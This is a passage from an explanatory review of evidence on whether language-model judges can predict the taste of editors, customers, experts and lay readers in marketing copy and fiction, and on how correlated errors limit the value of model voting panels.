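On a second set, 135 comments about someone's performance at events such as recitals, agreement fell to 70% (kappa 0.59). The model recognised all 31 blunt comments but only one of 14 veiled criticisms. The people who had labelled this set knew what each speaker privately thought, while the model was given only the words. The labellers could therefore tell that one speaker's "It was interesting" was a criticism, because that speaker had privately given the performance 0 out of 3.

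A judge may also misread the tone of a brand email if it can't see the earlier messages. "Thank you for your patience" is polite in a first message but insulting in a fourth.

The best result for tone comes from a study of "vibe-testing", or informally trying chatbots on one's own tasks to see which feels better. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) define tone fit as how well a response matches the tone, persona and style that the user requested or would expect. They had six graduate students compare pairs of answers to programming questions on behalf of an imagined user, either a novice who wanted detailed explanations or an advanced developer who wanted brevity. Three model judges made the same comparisons. For each of seven qualities, the students and models chose an answer or declared a tie.

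On ordinary questions, a model and a student agreed about tone 88% of the time (kappa 0.75), and two students agreed 98% of the time (kappa 0.94). Models and students agreed more on tone than on any of the other six qualities. They agreed only 57% of the time on clarity and 52% on how well the answer would fit into the user's work.

This is good evidence that models can judge tone at least sometimes. But it comes from only 24 pairs, and the researchers had already removed pairs on which the model judges disagreed too much about the overall winner. The students were also deciding which answer suited a user described in a few sentences, not which tone they liked themselves. That is closer to applying a brand guide than to approving an email.

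The same study included eight pairs of answers to questions rewritten to suit the imagined user. A model and a student agreed about tone only 47% of the time (kappa 0.12). Two students agreed 23% of the time, so there was little human consensus for the models to match. The students called the work exhausting and admitted to skimming some of the longer answers, which may explain much of the disagreement. The models agreed with each other 77% of the time, which on its own would have suggested that these pairs were fairly easy to judge.

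### What Amazon's reviewers rejected

*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque et al., 2025) reports a much larger test from Amazon. One of Anthropic's Claude models wrote 150,000 short search ads for 10,000 keywords, and human reviewers accepted or rejected each ad under the marketing team's guidelines.

The automatic evaluation split the work between code and a model judge, much as Fernhill's guide does. Code checked for offensive language, banned words such as "discounts" and ads that were too similar. The model judge scored each ad from 0 to 5 on relevance and on "generalization", meaning that the ad wasn't too narrow for the keyword. The system accepted an ad only if both scores reached a set threshold.

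The system agreed with the reviewers on 89.57% of the ads. It rejected 8.90% that they had accepted and accepted 1.53% that they had rejected. Liu and colleagues call this substantial alignment, but the reviewers had accepted 97.21% of the ads, so a system that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often. Kappa calculated from these figures is only about 0.16. The system caught about 45% of the ads that the reviewers rejected, and only about one in eight of its rejections matched theirs.

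The system may be somewhat better than it appears, because the reviewers made mistakes too. When the team rechecked a sample, 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were wrong. Because the reviewers accepted nearly all the ads, that 3% comes to about as many ads as they rejected in total. So some of the system's apparent false alarms were probably real faults, though at most about a third of them.

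A company may also tolerate many false alarms to keep bad ads out. The strictest thresholds reduced the share of wrongly accepted ads from 1.53% to 0.97%, but the ads that people had accepted and the system rejected then made up 35% of all ads. That could still make sense for a company that can generate replacements almost for free, since the automatic evaluation cost 200 times less than human review.

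Hardly any of this concerned voice. Nearly half the human rejections were for irrelevance, as when an ad for the keyword "Stanley Cup" was about hockey instead of the water bottle. Most of the other rejected ads were too specific or exaggerated. Reviewers rejected fewer than 2% of the bad ads for being "too creative", the reason closest to taste.

Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on "criteria drift", which found that people need criteria to grade texts but partly work out those criteria by grading. They therefore had people review a sample of ads, then used a second model to find where the judge and the people disagreed and to rewrite the judge's instructions.

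In one case, the original instructions covered the use of the keyword, phrases such as "Buy now", relevance and mentions of sales. The second model proposed six scores instead, for relevance, specificity, clarity, creativity, inclusivity and accuracy. It also proposed rejecting any ad that scored below 1 or above 4 for creativity, so the most creative ads would fail. That rule fits the marketing team's guidelines, which warn against ads so imaginative that they confuse shoppers, but an advertising agency might want to keep the most creative ads.

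The second model was better at suggesting criteria than at setting thresholds for them. With its thresholds, the judge agreed with people on 52% of a test set in which people had rejected at least a fifth of the ads. With thresholds set by experts, agreement was between 67% and 71%. Agreement with the original instructions had been 68%, so the revision helped little even with the experts' thresholds. Fernhill would have the same difficulty with "warm but not chummy", because a model could easily suggest scoring warmth but could not identify where the editors think chumminess begins.

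### What advertising professionals prefer

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) tested whether models can predict which marketing ideas professionals prefer. The researchers, from the company Springboards.ai, recruited 678 volunteers who work in advertising, marketing and strategy. The volunteers made 11,012 comparisons between short pieces by 16 models, without knowing which model had written each piece.

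The pieces covered 100 brands and came in three types. An "insight" was a surprising observation in under ten words, an "idea" was a campaign concept in under 50 words, and a "wild idea" was a less conventional concept meant to make headlines. Participants received no rubric. For each pair, they chose the piece they preferred, said the two were too similar, or skipped.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs in both orders, each using three sets of instructions: one based on an agency's creative brief, one that rewarded surprise and one adapted from EQ-Bench. The researchers ranked the 16 models once by the judges' choices and once by people's, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the three sets of instructions.

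| Type of piece | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Wild ideas | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.41 to 0.57 | 0.27 to 0.34 |
| Insights | 0.31 to 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.52 | 0.04 to 0.14 |

With the creative-brief instructions, the correlations for ideas and wild ideas ranged from 0.32 to 0.60. Across all three types and all three sets of instructions, they ranged from 0.04 to 0.63 and averaged 0.34. Changing the judge or the instructions could change the models' ranking considerably. All three judges often ranked OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals as a whole ranked it near the middle.

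Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges must not replace expert review. Their results don't support using the judges they tested, but are weaker evidence against model judges in general than they appear. The professionals found the 16 models almost equally good, and would prefer the best to the worst only about 61% of the time. If the comparisons were evenly spread, each model appeared in about 460 for each type of piece, which leaves its win rate uncertain by nearly five percentage points either way. Win rates between models were typically between 45% and 55%, so the human ranking is partly noise, and even a perfect judge couldn't have reproduced it exactly. With only 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only five of the 27 do.

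The judges are also old, and the benchmark tests ideas more than voice. A campaign concept can suit a brand and still need a copywriter to put it in the brand's words. Bhat and colleagues list control of brand voice as a separate reason to choose one model over another.

### How little is known about brand voice

There is little published evidence on brand voice itself. The studies above don't test whether a judge can predict which of two drafts a brand's own editors would publish. WritingPreferenceBench includes promotional writing, but its annotators scored creative quality rather than fit with a particular brand's voice.

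One of the few direct attempts to have a model judge brand voice is a company's small study of its own product. In *Aegix Pulse*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) had a system write social media posts for 96 invented tasks, with and without a profile of the brand's identity. A model judge scored each post three times for brand consistency and other qualities, without being told which version it was reading. Adding the profile raised the average score by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, an increase that could be due to chance.

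The judge's scores were fairly stable from one reading to the next. But human reviewers often disagreed with each other, and their scores didn't consistently show the same effects as the judge's. Zhao and colleagues plan to write clearer scoring criteria and train the reviewers. That may help, but the reviewers will still have no experience of the brand, because it is invented. Fernhill's editors might agree far more about Fernhill's voice, and a study of real editors judging their own brand would be much more useful.

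Distinctiveness is also hard to judge. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared emails that people and models wrote in a game, and found that the models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more. When a model rewrote a person's email, it moved it towards the same style. Many companies would be happy with that style, and it may well have made some of the emails more effective. But if several companies let similar models draft their emails, each email could pass a test for warmth and professionalism while the companies all came to sound alike. A judge that scores one email at a time would miss this unless it also had examples of the house style it should favour.

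### What customers do

Customers' behaviour is easier to record than editors' taste. Companies often measure it with an A/B test, which shows two versions of a text to different people and compares the results. If a model judge could predict the winner, a company wouldn't need to run the test.

Claims that a model judge can predict A/B test winners with high accuracy need scrutiny. Published collections of A/B tests mostly contain wins for the new version, partly because people like to publicise their successes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that a judge that always picks the changed page would therefore be right about 75% to 85% of the time. The study fixed its hypotheses and predictions in advance. Most of its results were negative, and the one approach that looked promising gave an inconclusive result on new tests.

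A model can correctly predict the direction of an effect but misjudge its size. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to predict how often Facebook users clicked on headlines from the website Upworthy between 2013 and 2015. The model predicted that phrasing a headline as a question would lower the click rate by 0.045 percentage points. The reported differences imply that the real drop was about 0.12 points. After the researchers adjusted the predictions using real clicks, the best estimate was 0.08 points, and its difference from the real drop was no longer statistically significant.

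Liu and colleagues also ran A/B tests, in which ads written for specific keywords got 8% more clicks on phones and 9% more on desktops than ads made from templates. The keyword-specific ads got more clicks mainly because the search engine showed them more often. Their click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared, didn't change significantly, although Liu and colleagues reported it in their summary as up to 9% higher. The tests compared two ways of writing ads, so they don't show whether the ads the judge scored highest did best with customers.

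Customers can also disagree with professionals. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people ads that used persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. Participants chose the AI-made ad over the human-made one 59.1% of the time, but those who correctly recognised an ad as AI-made were 21.2 percentage points less likely to choose it. The study didn't test a model judge, but it suggests that customers' reactions depend partly on who they think wrote the text, which a judge that considers only the words would miss.

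### The same words read aloud

Companies also speak to customers through phone lines and voice assistants, and may want the same brand voice across all of them. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested whether people's preferences carry over from text to speech. The study used 100 chatbot conversations, each with two possible responses, and converted the responses to speech with software. One group read the responses and another heard them, with about nine people rating each response in each format.

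The two groups preferred the same response in 53 of the 100 conversations, about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement is noise, since many pairs were close and the groups agreed more often when the preferences were strong. But the format also had an effect, which varied between conversations by more than chance would explain. It didn't consistently favour one kind of response, so a company couldn't correct for it with a simple adjustment.

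Longer responses got higher ratings in both speech and text, but length helped more in text. When explaining their choices, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers used "detail" more. The preferred response also changed between formats in 68% of conversations where it made sense only in light of the previous message, compared with 35% of the rest. All the speech in the main experiment used one neutral synthetic voice. A more expressive voice made listeners' ratings somewhat more like readers', and a recorded human voice might change them further.

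GPT-4o also rated the responses. Its average ratings differed from people's by 14 points out of 100 for text and 12 for speech. Broukhim and colleagues consider models viable substitutes for human raters in both formats, but that seems optimistic for close pairs. When listeners said they preferred one response to another, their ratings of the two differed by a median of only 20 points, so errors of 12 points could easily reverse the order.

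Results for real customer calls are mixed as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human judges on telecom and retail conversations, and found that the models' reliability depended on which quality they were scoring and how the researchers set them up. Even if a model judge predicted which emails Fernhill's editors would choose, Fernhill would need to test it again with human listeners before using it on a phone script.

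## Whose preferences should a model judge match?

Fernhill's editors, its customers and strangers paid to rate emails online may each prefer different emails. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless it specifies which group.

### One judge and two groups of people

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares a model judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those of two groups of people. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in six sizes, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest.

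The table shows correlations averaged over the four qualities. When the rater belongs to the group, the comparison is with the other members.

| Rater | Correlation with experts | Correlation with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest judge | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Largest judge | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One expert | 0.76 | not reported |
| One crowdworker | not reported | 0.62 |
| Average of the three experts | – | 0.04 |

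The largest judge agreed with the experts far more than the smallest judge did, but the two agreed with the crowdworkers almost equally. The largest judge's weakness can't explain this, because the experts' average score predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than that judge did. A developer would have rejected the largest judge after testing it only against the crowdworkers, but might have trusted it after testing it only against the experts.

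### Why agreement within a group isn't enough

Researchers often check that human ratings are reliable, and both groups passed this test. For coherence, the reliability R of the average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, which puts the human ceiling, √R, at 0.89 and 0.91. Dividing the judge's actual correlation by this ceiling corrects for noise in the ratings:

experts: 0.568 / 0.890 = 0.64

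crowdworkers: 0.030 / 0.911 = 0.03

The correction barely changes the crowdworkers' figure because their ratings contained little noise. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what they are supposed to measure. Suppose five people score 16 singers who all perform the same ten songs. If the five share a taste in songs and score only the song, their scores will agree closely but won't show who sings best.

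Narayanan suspects that something similar happened here. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is what chance would produce. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, so they seem to have responded partly to things that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

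That can't be the whole explanation, since chance alone would give the article about 6%. Most of the crowdworkers' agreement was about differences between summaries of the same article, yet those differences had almost nothing to do with the experts' scores or the summaries' length. It would be strange for five people to agree this well about which summaries are fluent and for three experts to see none of the same differences. A clerical error could produce the same pattern, for example if someone had attached the crowdworkers' scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, though there is no direct evidence that this happened. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce the published figures for agreement among crowdworkers, but an error of this kind would leave those figures unchanged.

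The experts scored everything twice and could see each other's first scores during the second round, which raised their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers scored once, without seeing anyone else's scores. The gap between the groups may therefore come from the procedure as much as from expertise, and Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work.

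It is also a single dataset, with judges from one model family and one prompt for each quality. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to test judges, and only this one had everything the full comparison required, including separate scores from two identifiable groups for the same texts. Most of the others combine their raters' scores or never had two groups, so nobody can tell how common such gaps are. A 2021 study found a similar gap in machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently and some automatic measures were closer to the professionals.

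### When models side with lay readers

Narayanan's judge agreed with experts, but model judges of very short stories have agreed with lay readers instead. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models to write four creative stories each. Each story could have up to five sentences and had to include a different set of three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After the researchers removed stories that were much too short or too long, 431 remained.

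Two experts and three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) scored all the stories from 1 to 5. Ninety-six lay readers used the same scale, giving five scores to each of 273 stories. The table gives the average creativity scores.

| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The researchers also measured the stories automatically. Human stories scored higher on novelty, surprise and diversity, while AI stories had a larger vocabulary and more complex sentences. The experts gave higher scores to stories that differed from others written from the same three words. Lay readers and models gave those stories lower scores and preferred stories with a larger number of different words. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complex language gives untrained readers an illusion of creativity.

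They may be right, but the automatic measures only weakly support the experts. Because the human stories were more diverse, any group that preferred them would appear to value diversity, whatever its real reasons. The experts, two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, could also have marked stories down because they recognised AI writing. Nobody had told them whether a person or a model wrote each story, but they guessed correctly 94% of the time.

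The experts had also read about 30 times as many stories as a typical lay reader, who scored around 14. The phrases "in the heart of the" and "in the heart of a" appeared 53 times in the AI stories. A reader may not notice such a phrase the first time but is probably sick of it after all 431 stories. An editor who reads hundreds of submissions is in the experts' position and a subscriber who reads one story is in the lay reader's, so they can disagree about a story and both be right about how much they enjoyed it.

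Larger groups of readers have also liked short passages of AI writing. In a New York Times quiz, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. With that many readers, the margin is unlikely to be due to chance, but the result could have been different with other passages. One objection is that short fragments don't test literature, because a paragraph can show good rhythm or a striking image but not whether a plot holds together or an ending works.

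The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a blind test with complete short stories. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author in a blind test*, 964 people voted on eight stories. An AI story got the highest rating, and the AI stories had a higher average rating than the human ones. As a group, the voters identified the origin of three stories correctly, got three wrong and couldn't decide on two. Hundreds of votes are enough to establish which of these eight stories readers liked, but eight stories are too few to say much about AI fiction in general.

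Experts' preferences can also change when the AI's writing changes. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it*, a researcher describes an experiment with readers who had graduate training in creative writing. These experts usually preferred human writing when the models had only instructions and a few examples to imitate, though lay readers often rated the AI's writing higher even then. After the researchers trained the models further on a particular author's books, the experts' preferences shifted sharply, and they often chose the AI's writing for both style and overall quality.

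In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed expert writers who had preferred AI writing, and found that the experience had shaken their confidence in their own taste and made them question what good writing is. If experts are revising their standards, a model judge that matched their preferences last year may not match them now.

### What readers believe about the author

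Readers' opinions of a story, like their opinions of an ad, may depend on who they think wrote it. In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested how much that matters. In their main experiment, each participant read either a human story or an AI story. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually had.

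Participants rated AI stories higher than human-written ones, but they also rated stories higher when they believed the author was human. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that the 1,682 participants rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing the author was human raised ratings by about 3%. The highest ratings went to AI stories that participants thought were written by humans, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

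In two further experiments, 905 adults read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at telling them apart. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better than others, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

If the label affects both kinds of story equally, telling readers who wrote each story would cut the AI stories' lead in quality from about 6% to about 3%. With a large enough penalty from the label, or a small enough initial lead, these readers would prefer the human stories even though readers who weren't told preferred the AI ones.

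*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short fiction, but the study was too small to detect an effect of the size Sears and Weisberg found, so it is weak evidence that there isn't one. The average rating was 4.72 for stories labelled as human, 4.52 for those labelled as AI and 4.37 for those with no label. The gap of 0.20 between the two labels is about 4%, close to Sears and Weisberg's result. The reported statistics imply around 250 participants, which would leave that gap uncertain by about 0.4 points either way. It's still puzzling that the unlabelled stories were rated lowest.

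A separate series of experiments used only AI-written samples and varied what participants believed about them. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that participants enjoyed the same text less and found it less authentic if they believed AI was involved. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the effect. In PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, one of the researchers points out that these results don't measure the quality of AI writing, since the text never changed.

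A simple model shows when this matters for a judge. Suppose a reader's rating is

rating = q(text) + b(label),

where q is how much the reader would like the text without a label and b is what the label adds or takes away. A judge that sees only the text can at best predict q. If a publisher is choosing between two AI drafts and will label both as AI, b is the same for both and cancels out, so the judge can still pick the better draft. If one draft is by a person and the other by a model, b doesn't cancel. An AI draft that leads by 0.1 points will lose if its label costs 0.2.

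Real readers may not fit this model, because the penalty can depend on the text. Many people would probably mind an AI-written condolence note more than an AI-written parcel notification. The label could therefore change which of two AI drafts readers prefer, for example by making the more personal one seem fake.

The publisher could tell the judge who wrote each draft. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) tested human readers and model judges on the same texts without labels, with true labels and with swapped labels. The models shared the readers' preference for human authors. But a judge may react to a label more or less strongly than readers do, so the publisher would have to compare its verdicts with those of readers who had seen the same labels.

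### What an average hides

A group's average rating can be misleading even when everyone in the group has the same information. Suppose a magazine has 100 subscribers, where 60 love ornate prose and 40 love plain prose. The editor has three stories and knows how each group would rate them.

| Story | The 60 ornate-prose readers | The 40 plain-prose readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
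| Plain | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Compromise | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A judge that predicts the average score perfectly will choose the compromise, which is nobody's favourite. That could be sensible if the magazine has room for only one story and wants to avoid annoying anyone. If it has room for two, it should print the ornate story and the plain one so that every subscriber gets a story they love, but the average scores alone don't show this.

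If the groups were the same size and had exactly opposite tastes, every story would get the same average. The subscribers would also often disagree with each other, so a researcher might conclude that they were careless or had no settled taste. The researcher could check this by asking the same people about several pairs of stories. Careless readers would switch between ornate and plain prose at random, while readers with a settled taste would keep choosing the same kind.

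A personalised judge avoids averaging by predicting a particular person's verdict. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built one in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* because majority votes can erase meaningful disagreement. They used 48 stories, each judged by three experts on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the story was free of clichés. The experts explained each of the 720 verdicts in writing.

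The method first trains a small model to produce two estimates of how likely a verdict of "yes" is. For one, the model gets the story, the question and a code for the expert. For the other, it gets the story, the question and the expert's explanation. The difference is the "curiosity score":

curiosity score = estimate with the explanation − estimate with the expert's code.

If the estimates are 1.5 with the explanation and −0.5 with the code, the score is 2, which means the explanation made a "yes" seem much more likely. A classifier then predicts the expert's verdict from the story, the question and the score.

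The largest model that Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues trained, with 7 billion parameters, matched the experts' verdicts with a kappa of 0.43. A model of the same size trained to write its own explanation with each verdict reached 0.17. The new method's correlation was about 0.6, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5 after it was given one example of the expert's past verdicts.

These results may be inflated, because the formula for the curiosity score includes the expert's explanation of the verdict that the classifier has to predict. An expert who writes that a story is full of clichés has revealed the verdict. The description of the testing procedure includes no mention of the explanations, but also no way to calculate the score without them. If the classifier did have the explanations, it wasn't predicting anyone's taste, and the comparison with GPT-5, which didn't have them, was unfair.

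Consistent with this suspicion, kappa rose to 0.51 when the researchers left one of the five questions out of training and tested the method on it. A method that had learned the experts' tastes would normally do worse on an unfamiliar question, though this one may have been easier.

Gu et al. and He et al. provide better evidence that personalised judges can work, because their judges had to predict each choice without seeing the person's explanation of it.

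Personalisation also requires past verdicts from each person, which a company with a million customers won't have. It could instead train a judge for each group of customers with similar tastes. The magazine would need only two judges and a way to tell which group a new subscriber belongs to.

### Experts, lay readers or the actual audience?

Whether experts' preferences should count depends on what the text is for. A writer who wants to win a literary prize has to please the jury, whether or not the public agrees. Likewise, an email that needs an editor's approval has to please the editor. But if the text is meant to please readers, an expert can only predict what they will like, as a copywriter does with a slogan.

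The best argument for relying on experts anyway is that they notice problems before other readers do, such as the piled-up metaphors that one of Hemingway-bench's professional writers objected to. Experts can also explain their objections, which helps a writer revise. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, the two experts agreed with each other more closely than the lay readers did, although Narayanan's results show why closer agreement alone doesn't settle who is right. Experts also sometimes disagree, as the AI safety researchers in *TASTE* did.

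Lay readers cost less, so a company can recruit many of them, and they resemble the readers of a text meant for the general public more than a panel of novelists would. But paid raters aren't a random sample of the public, and they read because they are paid to. Someone who never reads fantasy can still rate fantasy stories for money, and a judge that matches such raters has learned to predict the opinions of people who wouldn't have chosen to read the text.

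When the aim is to please a particular audience, that audience's preferences have the strongest claim, but they are hard to measure. Customers rarely compare two drafts side by side, and what they buy depends on the price and the author's name as well as the writing. An existing audience also leaves out people who might have joined if the writing had been different. A magazine that has printed ornate stories for ten years has probably lost most of the readers who like plain ones, so a judge trained on its subscribers' ratings will recommend more ornate stories.

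When these groups might disagree, a company can have each group score the same small set of texts and keep the scores separate. If Fernhill's customers loved the joke about the empty hole and its editors hated it, Fernhill would have to decide whose scores to train a judge on.

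## Does a panel of different models solve the problem?

Even after Fernhill has decided whose preferences count, it may find that no single model predicts them well. A common remedy is to have several models vote, in the hope that their individual biases will cancel out.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, made the mathematical argument for voting in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right, and a large enough group is almost certain to be.

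Accuracy improves quickly as the panel grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90%.

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they all heard the same misleading witness. The encyclopedia also mentions shared concepts, shared methods and a hot courtroom as influences that lead people to make the same errors. Language models share similar influences because their developers train them on much of the same text.

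The theorem also requires a correct answer, and according to the encyclopedia, judgements of taste may not have one. In a book chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a way around this. If voters are asked which option most people prefer, there is a correct answer, and they can be wrong about it. A model judge answers this kind of question when it predicts which email Fernhill's customers will like. The theorem can therefore apply to taste criteria, but only if the judges are usually right about the customers and don't all misjudge them in the same way.

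### Three small judges in place of GPT-4

In early 2024 the usual judge was GPT-4, which was expensive. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Pat Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed replacing it with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The three models voted on whether answers to factual questions were correct. For Chatbot Arena questions, the researchers averaged the models' scores. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

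The panel also agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did. On three sets of factual questions, its kappa with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. When the judges ranked chatbots, the panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the Arena's, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4's.

Voting explains less of this than it seems to. Haiku alone had kappas of 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87 on the factual questions, so the panel was hardly better than its best member. GPT-4 was a weak judge on this task, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. The judges also had a reference answer, which made their job much easier than judging a story. On the Arena ranking, the panel did beat its best members, which reached 0.88, but that ranking seems to have covered only about nine chatbots.

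### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a panel of nine model judges falls short of independence. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the test items were language-inference questions, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An example is deciding whether "a woman is travelling" follows from "a woman is carrying a suitcase through a station". A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

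If a judge's verdict counts as 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the correlation between two judges' errors, φ, shows how often they go wrong on the same items. Suppose that there are k judges, that each judge's errors have variance v, and that every pair of judges has the same correlation φ. The variance of the judges' average is then

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average of n independent judges would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

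n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if φ is 1 they are worth one. On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would be equivalent to three independent ones. Five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and the other four together add less than a quarter of a vote.

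The next table compares the panel's accuracy with its best member's and with Kohli's estimate for nine independent judges that each made the same kinds of error. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. RewardBench consists of pairs of chatbot answers, with the better answer in each pair decided in advance.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (estimate) |
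|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. That comparison slightly understates the value of a panel, because nobody can tell which judge is best without the correct labels. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a judge picked at random.

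All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, on which the panel's accuracy was only 63.1%.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

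Asking one model several times is even less useful. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took repeated verdicts from the same judge, with some randomness in its output, in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On a deliberately tricky set of paired answers, the error correlations for Alibaba's Qwen3 models were between 0.94 and 0.97, so by Kohli's formula five verdicts were worth barely more than one. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one verdict to 48.2% with five.

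The same researchers also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. Debating a strong partner raised a weak judge's accuracy by up to 32 points, but one such pair ended at 89.7%, compared with 90.0% for the stronger judge alone. The debate results are also hard to trust because the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict and didn't record how often that happened.

### Random errors and shared tastes

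None of Kohli's data involves creative writing, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for open-ended text. A company therefore can't assume that nine judges are worth 2.18 votes on its emails. The formula still applies, because it follows from the arithmetic of averages, but the company has to measure φ on its own texts. For a taste criterion, that requires human verdicts, because only they show when a judge is wrong.

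Suppose every model judge on a panel is biased toward ornate prose. A magazine's readers prefer the more ornate of two stories in 70% of pairs and the plainer one in the rest. Each judge picks the more ornate story 80% of the time, regardless of which one the readers prefer, and the plainer one the other 20%. These exceptions are random and independent across judges.

| Number of judges | Accuracy when readers prefer the ornate story | Accuracy when readers prefer the plain story | Overall accuracy |
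|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| 9 | 98% | 2% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Voting cancels out individual judges' slips, so a large panel nearly always picks the more ornate story. Overall accuracy rises a little, but the panel misses nearly all the plain stories that readers would have preferred. The judges' errors in this example correlate at 0.32, so nine judges are worth about 2.5 independent votes, which is close to what Kohli found on AlphaNLI.

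The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic jury theorem that allows for such cases. Voters may do worse than chance on some questions, as long as they do better than chance on more of them. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which voters do better than chance, plus half the share on which they are guessing.

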